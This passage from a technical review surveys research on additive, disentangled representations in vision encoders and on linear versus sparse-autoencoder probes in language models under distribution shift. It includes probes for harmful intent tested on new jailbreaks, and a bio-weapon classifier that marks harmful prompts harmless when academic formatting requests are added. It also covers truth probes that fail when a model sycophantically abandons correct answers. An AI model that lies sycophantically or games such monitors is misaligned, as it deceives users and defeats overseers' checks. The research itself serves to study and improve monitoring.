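| MPI3D | 64,800 photographs of objects on a robot arm | Object color (6), shape (6) and size (2), camera height (3), background color (3), two arm positions (10 each) |

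They used the averaging method from earlier, so the vector for a desert background is the centered average of the representations of the 612 desert pictures. Each animal, size and texture appears equally often in the desert, so their additive contributions cancel and only the desert's contribution remains. If the representation is additive, the 138 vectors found this way will reproduce all 39,168 representations.

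The $R^2$ scores here are computed after the projection and rescaling introduced earlier. For MPI3D, the projection leaves at most 40 dimensions. The rescaling, called whitening, gives every remaining direction the same variance. Uselis and colleagues show why whitening is needed with a two-dimensional representation that encodes the first of two concepts but not the second. Its $R^2$ is 0.991 without whitening, because the first concept accounts for nearly all the variance, and 0.564 with whitening.

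The pretrained encoders had whitened scores of 0.4 to 0.6, so roughly half of the rescaled variance was not additive. An encoder with random weights scored between 0.12 and 0.42, depending on the dataset, and every pretrained encoder scored higher than it did on the same images. The random encoder's higher scores are probably due more to the images than to the network. For example, when an object and its background occupy different pixels, changing the background's color changes the same pixels by the same amount, whatever the object's color.

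The encoders were also partly orthogonal. The average absolute cosine between directions for different concepts was about 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in the untrained encoder. Between directions for values of the same concept, it was 0.53 to 0.55. The earlier worst-case calculation for two-valued concepts showed that probes can start to fail once the cosine times the number of other concepts exceeds 0.5. MPI3D has seven concepts, so a cosine of 0.1 gives 6 × 0.1 = 0.6, and probes would not be guaranteed to work even on a fully additive encoder with this much overlap.

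Part of the drop from 0.32 may have little to do with separating concepts. If an untrained encoder's representations vary along only a few directions, any two concepts will overlap, and training that spreads the representations out will lower all the cosines. A further test on pictures described by an adjective and a noun fits this explanation. The untrained encoder had an average cosine of 0.49 both within and across the two concepts. In one CLIP model, all the averages were lower, at 0.07 across concepts, 0.10 between nouns and 0.14 between adjectives.

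### Accuracy on held-out combinations

For the main comparison, Uselis and colleagues trained one linear probe per concept on a random 10 percent of the combinations and tested it on another 10 percent. They averaged the accuracy over concepts and plotted it against $R^2$. More additive encoders tended to be more accurate on all three datasets, and the untrained encoder had the lowest accuracy and $R^2$. The trend held when they trained on between 0.1 and 99.9 percent of the combinations, although it flattened where accuracy was close to 100 percent.

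As in the random splits that Xu and colleagues used, many of these combinations are new only in a weak sense. On dSprites, the probe's training set includes each pair of horizontal and vertical positions about 180 times. PUG-Animal is a harder test because the dataset has only nine pictures of each animal against each background, so about 43 percent of the test pictures show an animal and background that never appear together in the training set. With 0.1 percent of PUG-Animal, the training set has 39 pictures, too few to include all 68 animals, so the test set includes new animals as well as new combinations.

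The combinations are also new to the probe, but the encoder may have seen similar ones in pretraining. To reduce this problem, Uselis and colleagues repeated the test without training any probes. They used CLIP-style text encoders to turn captions such as "A picture of a small object" into the readout's weights, and chose pictures with combinations that are unlikely to occur on the web. More additive encoders were again more accurate. Because this readout isn't trained on any part of the dataset, the test measures accuracy on unusual pictures, not transfer from one part of the grid to another.

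All of these pictures have one main object. With two objects, a purely additive code can't distinguish some scenes. A red square beside a blue circle has the same concept values as a blue square beside a red circle, so adding one vector for each value gives the same total for both. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) uses the term "binding information" for which features belong to which object. It finds that a vision transformer's single summary vector for a picture contains less than half of this information. The binding information in the vector is largely quadratic, so it depends on products of features, like the third coordinate in the earlier shape-and-color example. Some of the variance that lowers $R^2$ may therefore be useful.

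### CLIP on unfamiliar adjective-noun pairs

The adjective-noun pictures come from ImageNet-AO, a dataset that Abbasi, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah designed to be new to CLIP (*Deciphering the Role of Representation Disentanglement*, 2024). They paired 1,000 ImageNet class names with 140 adjectives and used an image generator to make pictures of the pairs, such as a straw bathtub and a fluffy warplane. People discarded pictures that lacked the object or the attribute. The researchers then removed pairs that occurred in the captions of several large training sets, along with pictures that closely resembled one in those sets. About 60,000 pictures of 21,000 pairs remained. OpenAI's training set is private, so the researchers could check only indirectly whether the pictures were new to its models.

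CLIP had to choose among all 21,000 pairs. The more accurate models tended to have higher disentanglement scores, including DCI. Text representations had higher scores than image representations. Two of the scores, informativeness and explicitness, measure how well a probe can recover the object and the attribute, so correlating them with accuracy is close to comparing two kinds of accuracy.

Abbasi and colleagues tested additivity more directly with a retrieval task. They added the text representation of a new adjective to the representation of a picture, then looked for the picture nearest to the result. For the best model, which was trained on the DataComp dataset, that picture had both the original object and the new adjective in only 36 percent of cases. The rate was 27 percent for a model trained on LAION, 22 percent for OpenAI's model, and 9 to 10 percent for two models trained on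 much smaller datasets. This ranking broadly matches the models' accuracy on ImageNet-AO.

The results of their final experiment are less consistent. On 3DShapes, they identified the 100 coordinates that mattered most for each factor and counted how many the factors shared. They also took two pictures that differed only in the object's color and counted how many coordinates they had to swap between the two representations before CLIP matched each representation to the other picture's color.

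| Training data | Model | Accuracy on new pairs | Shared coordinates | Coordinates to swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION | ViT-L/14 | 64.6% | 2 | 40 |
| LAION | ViT-B/16 | 61.6% | 5 | 60 |
| LAION | ViT-B/32 | 61.1% | 7 | 90 |
| OpenAI | ViT-L/14 | 52.3% | 3 | 5 |
| OpenAI | ViT-B/16 | 49.2% | 4 | 10 |
| OpenAI | ViT-B/32 | 47.1% | 6 | 30 |
| CC | ResNet-50 | 26.6% | 15 | 200 |
| YFCC | ResNet-50 | 12.2% | 21 | 250 |

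Abbasi and colleagues conclude that more accurate models have fewer shared coordinates and need fewer swaps. This pattern holds within each of the first two training sets and for the two weakest models, but not when LAION models are compared with OpenAI models. All three OpenAI models needed fewer swaps than any LAION model, yet they were about 12 to 14 points less accurate than the LAION models of the same design. The count of shared coordinates also favors ViT-L/14 because its representations have 768 coordinates, compared with 512 for the two smaller transformers, so two lists of 100 are less likely to overlap by chance.

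They suggest that language is naturally divided into separate concepts and that matching pictures to captions passes this structure on to the image encoder. Caption matching cannot be the only source of the structure, since the DINO encoders were also partly additive and were trained without captions.

### Same-different judgments in vision transformers

*Beyond the Doors of Perception* (Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2024) studied an object comparison task. Each picture shows two objects, each with one of 16 shapes and one of 16 colors, and the network should answer "same" only if both shape and color match. In a harder version with two pairs of objects, the network must decide whether each pair matches, and then whether the two pairs have the same relation.

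The researchers fine-tuned five pretrained vision transformers and trained a sixth from scratch. To test new combinations, they used only two colors for each shape during training, which covered 32 of the 256 possible objects. The test pictures showed each shape in colors it had not had during training.

Lepori and colleagues measured disentanglement by editing the representation. A good network classifies a picture of a red square and a blue square as "different". If part of the representation holds only color, copying "red" from another picture into the blue square's representation should change the answer to "same". For each layer, they searched for a subspace that made such swaps work, once for color and once for shape. The score is the average of the best success rate for color and the best for shape, where the success rate is the share of swaps that produced the expected answer.

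Networks with higher scores did better on familiar objects, on new combinations, and on objects whose shapes and colors were both new. The table gives accuracy on familiar and new combinations. MAE, or masked autoencoding, trains a network to fill in hidden parts of pictures.

| Pretraining | Pictures (millions) | Two objects, familiar / new | Two pairs, familiar / new |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 | 98.5 / 98.5 | 98.0 / 98.3 |
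| DINOv2 | 142 | 98.5 / 98.5 | 96.4 / 94.7 |
| ImageNet labels | 14.2 | 95.7 / 95.7 | 92.3 / 84.0 |
| DINO | 1.28 | 92.3 / 94.7 | 94.7 / 85.2 |
| MAE | 1.28 | 94.9 / 94.9 | 85.3 / 85.3 |
| None | 0 | 76.5 / 76.0 | 50.0 / 50.0 |

On the simpler task, new combinations were rarely harder than familiar ones, so the correlation there is with general skill at the task. The harder task produced gaps of 8 to 10 points for two networks, but MAE had no gap despite its modest accuracy. The disentanglement score also depends on the network's answers. A network that is bad at comparing objects will often answer wrongly after a swap, even if it stores color and shape separately. Some of the pictures used to find the subspaces also contained the held-out combinations, which is why Lepori and colleagues call the correlation unsurprising.

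They also took networks trained on pictures of all 256 objects against plain white backgrounds and tested them on realistic scenes, with solid objects on textured tables in a sunlit room. CLIP was still 93.9 percent accurate, but DINOv2 fell from 99.5 percent on the simple pictures to 48.0 percent, which is chance. DINOv2 had represented shape and color in a highly disentangled way on the simple pictures, so disentanglement was not enough to protect it from a large shift. The objects, lighting and viewing angles also changed, so the failure can't be attributed to the background alone.

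### Training CLIP on chosen mixtures of styles

Studies of existing CLIP models cannot control what data the models were pretrained on. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* by training their own models. They started from mostly natural photographs, added drawings and paintings in up to five styles, and tested each model on classes that its training data did not include in the test style. The table shows accuracy on sketches of those classes. The columns differ in which sketches, if any, the training set included.

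| Other training pictures | No sketches | Sketches of other classes among the possible answers | Sketches of classes outside the possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs | 19.5% | 19.2% | 27.1% |
| Photographs and other styles | 30.1% | 28.1% | 36.9% |

A model that had seen sketches of some classes did slightly worse on sketches of the remaining classes than a model that had never seen a sketch. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the first model had learned a shortcut. If all the training sketches show cats or horses, the model can learn that any sketch is probably a cat or a horse. Training on sketches of classes that were not possible answers taught the model about the style without creating this shortcut, and accuracy rose by about 8 points. A model that also trained on sketches of the test classes did better still, reaching 44.3 percent, so seeing the style and the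 classes separately was not as good as seeing them together.

They compared the models' features using sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a representation as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. In models trained on more styles, the proportion of the most important features that were common across styles was 3 to 7 percentage points higher. These models also generalized better, another positive correlation between orderly features and accuracy.

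The results for quick doodles suggest the opposite. A model trained on many styles, including doodles of some classes, correctly classified 50.7 percent of doodles from those classes and 1.7 percent from the others. Its representations of doodles were also separate from those of other pictures. Kempf and colleagues traced this separation to captions that named the style and retrained the model with neutral captions. The representations of doodles then aligned with those of other styles, but accuracy on classes the model had not seen as doodles fell to 0.7 percent. The intermediate layers still processed doodles differently. Good alignment in the final representation, where Uselis and colleagues measure additivity, may therefore be misleading about how the network will treat a new combination. Kempf and colleagues did not measure $R^2$, so their result does not directly test additivity.

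### From correlation to cause

A stronger encoder could be both more additive and more accurate without one causing the other. In the same-different experiments, the two networks pretrained on the most pictures were the most accurate and had the clearest disentanglement. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) proposes pretraining frequency as a predictor, which doesn't involve the geometry of the representation. Additivity can also arise without training on new combinations. When Uselis and colleagues optimized representations and probes directly for ordinary classification, $R^2$ was at least 0.7 in most settings.

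But an encoder's strength depends on how it is measured. Abbasi and colleagues found that SigLIP models with better ImageNet accuracy did slightly worse on the new adjective-noun pairs. It would help to know whether $R^2$ still predicts accuracy on new combinations among encoders with similar accuracy on familiar ones, or among encoders trained on the same pictures.

Part of the correlation may also be built into the score. $R^2$ falls when non-additive variation is large in the directions that the probes use, and variation in those directions also makes the probes less accurate. Suppose a probe reads a two-valued concept that contributes $+1$ or $-1$ along its direction, and everything else adds roughly Gaussian variation with variance $\sigma^2$. Along that direction,

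$$R^2 = \frac{1}{1+\sigma^2}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. An $R^2$ of 0.4 gives an accuracy of 79 percent and an $R^2$ of 0.6 gives 89 percent. This would be true of familiar combinations as well as new ones, unless the probe had memorized the familiar ones. Uselis and colleagues found that the non-additive part was spread over many directions without a dominant pattern, so treating it as noise is not far-fetched. To show that additivity matters for new combinations in particular, one would have to relate it to the drop in accuracy from familiar to new combinations.

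The datasets also limit the conclusion. PUG-Animal, dSprites and ImageNet-AO are computer-generated, and MPI3D consists of photographs taken under controlled conditions. The averaging method relies on balanced grids. In ordinary photographs, most cows stand on grass, so the average cow vector would partly represent grass. Regression can separate the two if enough cows appear elsewhere, but it needs labels for both and can fit some noise. In the adjective-noun test, Uselis and colleagues fitted vectors for 80 adjectives and 80 nouns to 3,243 pictures, a fit that would give an $R^2$ of about 0.05 even on pure noise. Their untrained encoder scored below 0.1 on this test, so fitting noise has too small an effect to explain the pretrained encoders' scores.

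A causal test would train one architecture on one dataset and vary only how additive the representation becomes, for example by penalizing its non-additive part. The amount of training, the available labels and the accuracy of probes on familiar combinations should stay the same. A second penalty, similar in strength but with no effect on additivity, would show whether any extra constraint has the same effect. If additivity matters, accuracy on new combinations should increase with the strength of the first penalty.

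Replacing each picture's vector in a frozen representation with the sum of its concept vectors would avoid the retraining, but it would not be a fair test, because choosing which vectors to add requires the labels of the test pictures. A fair test would need an edit that depends only on the representation and is learned without the held-out combinations.

The surveys of existing encoders did not include a test of this kind. Outside vision, *When Does Disentanglement Enable Compositional Generalization?* (2026) builds a recurrent network to separate the elements of a sequence from the relations between them. The design is based on a theoretical bound in which overlap between the two adds to the error on new combinations. In vision, the closest work is by Lepori and colleagues, who trained transformers from scratch with two added losses. The first trained one half of an early layer's representation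 to predict an object's shape and the other half to predict its color. The second encouraged the network to attend first within objects and then between them.

| Added loss | Two objects, familiar / new | Two pairs, familiar / new |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 / 76.0 | 50.1 / 50.0 |
| Disentanglement | 94.6 / 86.1 | 54.4 / 54.1 |
| Attention | 93.9 / 92.3 | 50.1 / 50.1 |
| Both | not reported | 94.1 / 77.4 |

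On the simpler task, the disentanglement loss raised accuracy by 10 points on new combinations, but by 18 points on familiar ones. The attention loss did better on new combinations without training the network to represent shape and color separately. On the harder task, the attention loss alone had no effect on test accuracy, and the disentanglement loss alone had very little. Together, they raised accuracy on new combinations to 77 percent. Disentangled features can therefore help with new combinations, at least when the network also learns to compare objects.

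Even this experiment changed more than the geometry. The disentanglement loss gave the network shape and color labels that ordinary training lacked, and without added losses the network could not fit its training data well. A useful control would supply the same labels but let both probes read from the whole representation. The loss also rewarded each half of the representation for containing its own property without penalizing it for containing the other, so the representation was not necessarily disentangled or additive.

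## Tests on language models: probes and sparse-autoencoder features under shift

Uselis and colleagues measured how additive an encoder's features already were. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of trained networks, have tried to extract separate features from language models after training. In most direct comparisons, classifiers built on these features have done worse than ordinary linear probes when the topic, language or format of the text changed, even though separate features should help a classifier keep working under such changes.

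### Why separated features might transfer

When Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind collected harmful and harmless requests to train a probe, they found that the harmless requests included questions while the harmful ones were all instructions. A linear probe can put weight on any direction that differs between the two classes, including one for question marks, which would make a harmful question look partly harmless. A probe that read only a feature for harmful intent would avoid this problem.

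Language models seem to contain features that stay the same across very different inputs. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted up to 34 million features from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and found that they responded to text in multiple languages and to images.

They used a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, the tool with which Kempf and colleagues compared CLIP models. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector $h$ for each token at each layer. An SAE rewrites that vector as a much longer list $z$ in which almost every entry is zero, and then reconstructs the vector from the list:

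$$z = \sigma(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d z + b_d .$$

The entries of $z$ are called latents. The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero, and in some designs small positive values too. A common training objective is

$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 ,$$

which penalizes both reconstruction error and the total size of the latents. Other designs keep only a fixed number of the largest latents. Each latent multiplies one column of $W_d$, and these columns form the dictionary. One SAE for Google's Gemma 2 9B model has about 131,000 latents for vectors of 3,584 numbers, and only about 114 of them are active at a typical token. Training doesn't use concept labels, so researchers work out what a latent represents by looking at the texts that activate it.

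To build a sparse probe, a researcher picks the $k$ latents whose average values differ most between the two classes and trains a linear classifier on those alone. This selection doesn't favor relevant differences over irrelevant ones. Suppose a harmful-intent latent is active on 80 percent of harmful requests and 10 percent of harmless ones, while a question-mark latent is active on no harmful requests and 75 percent of harmless ones. If both latents have a value of 1 when active, their class averages differ by 0.70 and 0.75, so a probe with $k = 1$ would use the question-mark latent.

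Most of the tests below report the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and an AUC of 0 means the probe separates the classes perfectly but in the wrong order.

### Harmful requests and new jailbreaks

Smith and colleagues expected sparse probes to do worse than linear probes on familiar data but better under a shift. They tested this on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The task was to detect harmful intent, including in requests with a jailbreak, which is text designed to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. The training set had 4,046 examples. It included four jailbreaks and two harmless uses of harmful-looking text, such as asking how many words it contains. The OOD set had 3,850 examples from other sources, with two new jailbreaks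 and two new harmless uses, such as asking for synonyms.

The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the OOD set. The best single latent could not fit the training set. Sparse probes with about 20 latents fit the training data and did well on familiar test data, but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the OOD set. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

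The small number of latents was only part of the problem, because the SAE's reconstruction $\hat h$ had also lost information that mattered mainly on OOD data. Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on $\hat h$, which draws on all the active latents. Compared with a probe on the original vectors, its AUC was 0.002 lower on familiar test data but 0.048 lower on the OOD set. When the SAE was trained further on chats, the OOD gap was 0.039.

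The comparison was not entirely fair to SAEs. The researchers used latents to find spurious differences, such as the question marks, and then removed those differences from the data for both kinds of probe. The linear probe might have transferred less well without this cleaning. Its near-perfect score also left little room for a sparse probe to do better, so a harder task would be more informative.

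### From English to French, and other shifts

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse-autoencoder probes with logistic regression, which is an ordinary linear probe, and four other standard classifiers. The comparison covered 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. The researchers used Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B.

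With many methods and tasks, some sparse probes will beat the other methods by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tested whether someone who picks the method that does best on validation data would do better with sparse probes among the choices. With plenty of training data, this person would pick a sparse probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and do slightly worse overall than without them. Adding sparse probes also brought no average benefit when training data were scarce or one class was rare. In a direct comparison on data with some wrong labels, sparse probes did no better than logistic regression.

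To test performance under distribution shift, they compared logistic regression with one sparse probe on eight tasks. They translated the test texts in three tasks. In three others, they altered the spelling of people's names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. The last two used harder versions of standard tests of grammar and logical entailment. Logistic regression generalized better overall.

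One possible reason is that the sparse probes relied on spurious latents. To check this, the researchers had a language model rank eight latents by their relevance to each of three tasks, then removed the less relevant ones. Keeping only the top latent raised the OOD AUC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another. These gains were much smaller than the drop from familiar to shifted data, so spurious latents were not the main cause.

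The latents themselves could also fail to transfer. One task was to detect the phrase "living room", and the SAE had a latent that seemed to represent mentions of living rooms. Its AUC was 0.99 on English text and 0.64 on French translations. It did not activate on the French phrase, and it activated less on translations into other languages than on the English.

A simple example shows how a linear probe could avoid this failure. Suppose the phrase adds $(1, 1, 0)$ to the representation in English and $(1, 0, 1)$ in French, where the first coordinate is the shared meaning and the others are specific to each language. A latent that adds the first two coordinates gets a pre-activation of 2 for the English phrase, 1 for the French phrase and 0 for sentences without it. The SAEs for Gemma 2 set everything below a learned threshold to zero. If the threshold is 1.5, the latent outputs 2, 0 and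 0, so it can't distinguish French sentences with the phrase from those without it. A linear probe with the same weights outputs 2, 1 and 0, so it still can. The SAE may have another latent for the French phrase, but training a probe on the SAE's latents with English text wouldn't lead it to use that one.

In this example, the latent fails in much the same way as a contaminated neuron. The cause may be different, since the English-specific part is not independent of the phrase. But an SAE's encoder is also a layer of nonlinear neurons trained by gradient descent, so feature contamination could occur there too, though Kantamneni and colleagues did not test for it.

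### Cases where sparse features did better

*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, by Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic, found an advantage for SAE features under a large shift. The researchers trained classifiers on synthetic prompts to detect requests related to biological weapons. In one test, they translated prompts into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded them in base64, which represents text as strings of letters, digits and symbols. On these prompts, the classifier trained on SAE features had an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for one trained on raw activations. But on prompts written by people, the classifier trained on raw activations did slightly better.

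Two differences in the setup may explain why this result differs from the others. The SAE's training data contained extra text about biology, which improved the classifier on all the test sets except the human-written one. The classifier also used each latent's maximum over the whole prompt, while Kantamneni and colleagues mostly used only the last token. Taking the maximum makes sense for a latent that represents a concept, since the concept may appear anywhere in the prompt, but less sense for a single coordinate of the raw activations, which usually doesn't represent anything in particular. The classifier on raw activations may therefore have been a weak baseline.

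Kantamneni and colleagues tested a stronger one, which learns both what to look for and which tokens to look at:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\,(h_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{h_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{h_s \cdot q}} .$$

The vector $q$ determines how much weight each token $t$ gets, and $v$ is an ordinary probe direction. Sparse probes that used only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2 percent of tasks. On a random 60 of the tasks, taking the maximum over all tokens raised this to 19.6 percent, but with the stronger baseline it fell to 8.7 percent. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes the same pattern throughout the project, with promising SAE results disappearing once the researchers found a good baseline. But these win rates are for ordinary test data, so they do not show whether the stronger baseline would also close the gap on translated prompts.

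Using SAE features did not stop the Anthropic classifier from relying on a spurious correlation. In the synthetic data, requests for academic formatting, such as an abstract or a 2,000-word limit, were more common in harmless prompts. The classifier had learned to treat a latent for this formatting as a sign of harmlessness, and the latent helped the researchers find the shortcut. When Bricken and colleagues added such requests to 300 harmful prompts, both classifiers labeled almost all of them harmless.

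Ordinary probes can also reveal such shortcuts. In one task, the AI-written texts were more likely than the human-written ones to end in a period. Kantamneni and colleagues first noticed this through a latent, but they also found it by running an ordinary probe on 2.8 million tokens of text and checking where it responded most strongly.

A few other results are favorable. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes probes that detect personal information in text, and reports that sparse probes transferred from synthetic to real data much better than other probes. Goodfire is an interpretability company that sells this kind of work, so an independent replication would be especially useful.

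*Sparse Autoencoders for Low-N Protein Function Prediction and Design* (2025) applies SAEs to a model trained on protein sequences. With few labeled examples, SAE features predicted the function of new protein variants better than the model's own representations in 58 percent of the comparisons. On two of the harder kinds of shift, the figure was 69 percent. SAE features might therefore help most when labels are scarce, but Kantamneni and colleagues found no such benefit for text.

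### Truth probes on new topics and formats

Linear probes transferred almost perfectly in the harmful-intent experiment, but they have been less reliable for truth. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to tell true statements from false ones for five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. Each probe had an AUC above 0.95 on the kind it was trained on and transferred well to the other four.

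The same probes almost completely failed, with an AUC of about 0.55, on sycophantic lying, where the model abandons its original answer to a science question to agree with a user who claims expertise. They did equally badly when a prompt asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. In this second test, Ying and colleagues counted true statements as lies because the user expected false ones, so a probe that still tracked factual truth would have an AUC near 0 rather than 0.55. The result suggests that the prompt changed how the model represented true and false statements, so the probe could no longer tell them apart.

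A single linear probe trained on all the domains did well on all of them. The model therefore had a direction that worked on every domain, but training on one domain didn't find it. Ying and colleagues also removed several of these general directions from the representations and trained new probes on individual domains. The new probes were still accurate on their own domain but close to chance on the others. So a model can contain both directions that transfer and directions that don't, and data from one domain may not distinguish between them.

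To predict which probes would transfer, they compared probe directions $w_A$ and $w_B$ with a modified cosine similarity,

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test representations. This explained 98 percent of the variance in AUC across pairs of domains, while ordinary cosine similarity explained 56 percent. The ordinary cosine gives equal weight to all 8,192 dimensions, although the data vary substantially along fewer than 100.

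The near-perfect prediction is less surprising given that the formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Probe $B$ is trained on the test domain and is accurate there, so any probe whose scores closely follow those of $B$ will be accurate too. The measure also requires labeled data from the new domain to train $B$, so it can explain a transfer failure but cannot predict one before those labels exist.

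Training a model to be a chat assistant seems to make truth probes transfer less well to sycophantic lying. Probes trained on ordinary truths reached an AUC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the 8B and 70B Llama models before this training, but only 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that transfer also depends on the layer. They trained probes in Llama 3.1 8B on affirmative statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". From layer 4 onward, the probes were nearly perfect on affirmative statements. But in layers 4 to 10, their AUC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning they almost always ranked false statements as more likely to be true than true ones. In the middle layers, probes trained the same way worked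 well on both kinds of statement.

A likely explanation is that the early layers represent whether the city and country match. A match makes a plain statement true but a negated one false, so the truth directions for the two kinds of statement point roughly opposite ways and the abstraction score is negative. Later layers have combined the match with the "not" and represent truth more directly.

Probes also did poorly on harder statements. A probe trained on statements that two cities were both in a given country had an AUC of 0.57 on statements that required counting how many of five cities were in the country. A probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82, so the answer was partly decodable, but along a different direction from the first probe's. On arithmetic with three operations, even a probe trained on that task had an AUC of only 0.59 under one prompt, which is mainly a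 failure of linear decodability rather than transfer. The harder statements were also longer, which may have affected the results.

Changing the wording of the prompt can also make an existing probe less accurate while making it easier to train one that transfers. Adding "Is the following correct?" made the truth direction for simple facts nearly orthogonal to the direction found without the question. In some layers, a probe trained without the question did much worse on prompts that included it. But with such instructions, probes trained on one-step arithmetic transferred perfectly to simple facts.

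Differences in training data may partly explain why harmful intent transferred so much better. Smith and colleagues trained their probe on harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks and on harmful-looking text used for harmless purposes, so the probe could not rely on alarming words alone. The truth probes that failed had each been trained on a single kind of statement. When Ying and colleagues trained on all domains, the failures largely disappeared, even though the model's features had not changed.

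### Is the dictionary to blame?

SAEs may have done poorly because they did not find the right features, so their results do not show that separated features fail to help. In the harmful-intent experiment, the SAE reconstruction had lost useful information. Bricken and colleagues similarly found that where SAE features did worse than raw activations, adding a classifier's predictions from the part the SAE left unexplained, $h - \hat h$, closed the gap.

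This is easier to check on synthetic data, where the true features are known. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), linear probes trained to detect individual features had an average F1 score of 0.974, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. The best SAE scored about 0.88, so it did not isolate the features as well as linear probes could detect them.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues used synthetic data to test generalization to new combinations of features. In a small version of the task, features 1 and 2 or features 2 and 3 occur together in training, and features 1 and 3 occur together only at test. The features are in superposition, and only a few are active at once. Given the true dictionary, a method that searches for the best sparse code separately for each input was about 97 percent accurate on new combinations, even with 10,000 features. SAE codes had no consistent advantage over raw activations.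 The same search with the SAE's dictionary did not help, because many of the dictionary's vectors pointed in the wrong directions.

An older method of learning the dictionary did better on problems with up to 500 features, where it reached 92 percent on new combinations, compared with 83 percent for a linear probe, but it fell behind on larger problems. Separated features can therefore improve generalization when the dictionary is good enough. However, these data were built from sparse features, and the label depended on only one of them. On real activations from Gemma 2 2B, the same method averaged 95.8 percent on eight text tasks, against 95.6 percent for linear probes and 94.6 percent for an SAE. None of those tasks involved a shift, because no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text.

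The theory gives another reason to expect linear probes to struggle eventually. Barin-Pacela and colleagues compare how many dimensions a representation needs for recovering $k$ active features out of $n$. Ignoring constants, the requirements are

$$k \log\frac{n}{k} \;\text{ for nonlinear recovery}, \qquad \frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{n}{k} \;\text{ for linear recovery}.$$

With a million features and 100 active at once, these requirements come to about 920 and 20,000 dimensions. Many language models have a few thousand dimensions, which meets the first requirement but not the second. However, these are requirements for recovering every feature, and a probe for harmful intent has to recover only one.

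Even a perfect dictionary might not help with a concept such as harmful intent. Smith and colleagues point out that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few features, particularly because it depends on the labelers' judgment. A linear probe can add up hundreds of weak signals, while a sparse probe can use only a few. A sparse probe could therefore fail as much because of the choice of concept as because of the quality of the dictionary.

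Some information may also be encoded nonlinearly, so that neither an SAE's dictionary nor a linear probe would capture it fully. To look for such information in OpenLLaMA 3B, a small language model, Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, trained an SAE on a middle layer and then a second model to predict the SAE's errors from its latents. The second model combined a linear part with one that used products of pairs of latents, like the product of shape and color in the earlier example. Together, the two parts reduced the error by 23.4 percent, but the products accounted for only 4.5 percent of that improvement, or about 1 percent of the original error.

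When Claflin trained all the parts together, the linear part alone reduced the distortion of the language model's output by 50.9 percent, and adding the products increased the reduction to 51.9 percent. He also found a component whose effect on word choice depended on the combination of formality and emotion. The interaction was statistically significant ($p = 0.027$), but he had picked the component from 7,500 because it responded strongly to those same conditions, so this is weak evidence.

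A small share of the total error could still matter for a particular concept. But nonlinear encoding cannot explain why sparse probes did worse on harmful intent, because a linear probe on the same activations reached an AUC of 0.999 on the shifted data.

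## Training conditions that make features more linear

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that pre-training on sufficiently diverse data linearizes irrelevant features rather than removing them, so that they are no longer nonlinearly coupled to the core features. This would explain why networks such as CLIP do relatively well on unfamiliar pictures. If so, more diverse training data could reduce contamination even if the network still represents every background. Their evidence is limited, but other work on how training produces linear features helps to show when the conjecture might be true.

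### Reading the style of a picture from CLIP

PACS is a set of pictures of seven kinds of object in four styles, or domains: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 conventionally on the first three domains and tested it on sketches. They also trained linear probes to identify the object on two frozen CLIP models, again without sketches. Finally, they trained a linear probe on each of the three representations to identify the domain.

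| Model | Accuracy, familiar domains | Accuracy, sketches | Error in identifying the domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-ViT-B/16 | 99.68% | 91.59% | 0.06% |
| CLIP-RN50 | 97.35% | 85.67% | 0.19% |
| Conventional ResNet-50 | 99.28% | 76.47% | 1.02% |

Many methods for OOD generalization try to make the domain impossible to decode from the representation, so that the readout cannot rely on it. Here, the models whose representations made the domain easiest to decode did best on sketches. This fits the conjecture, which predicts that irrelevant features stay in the representation.

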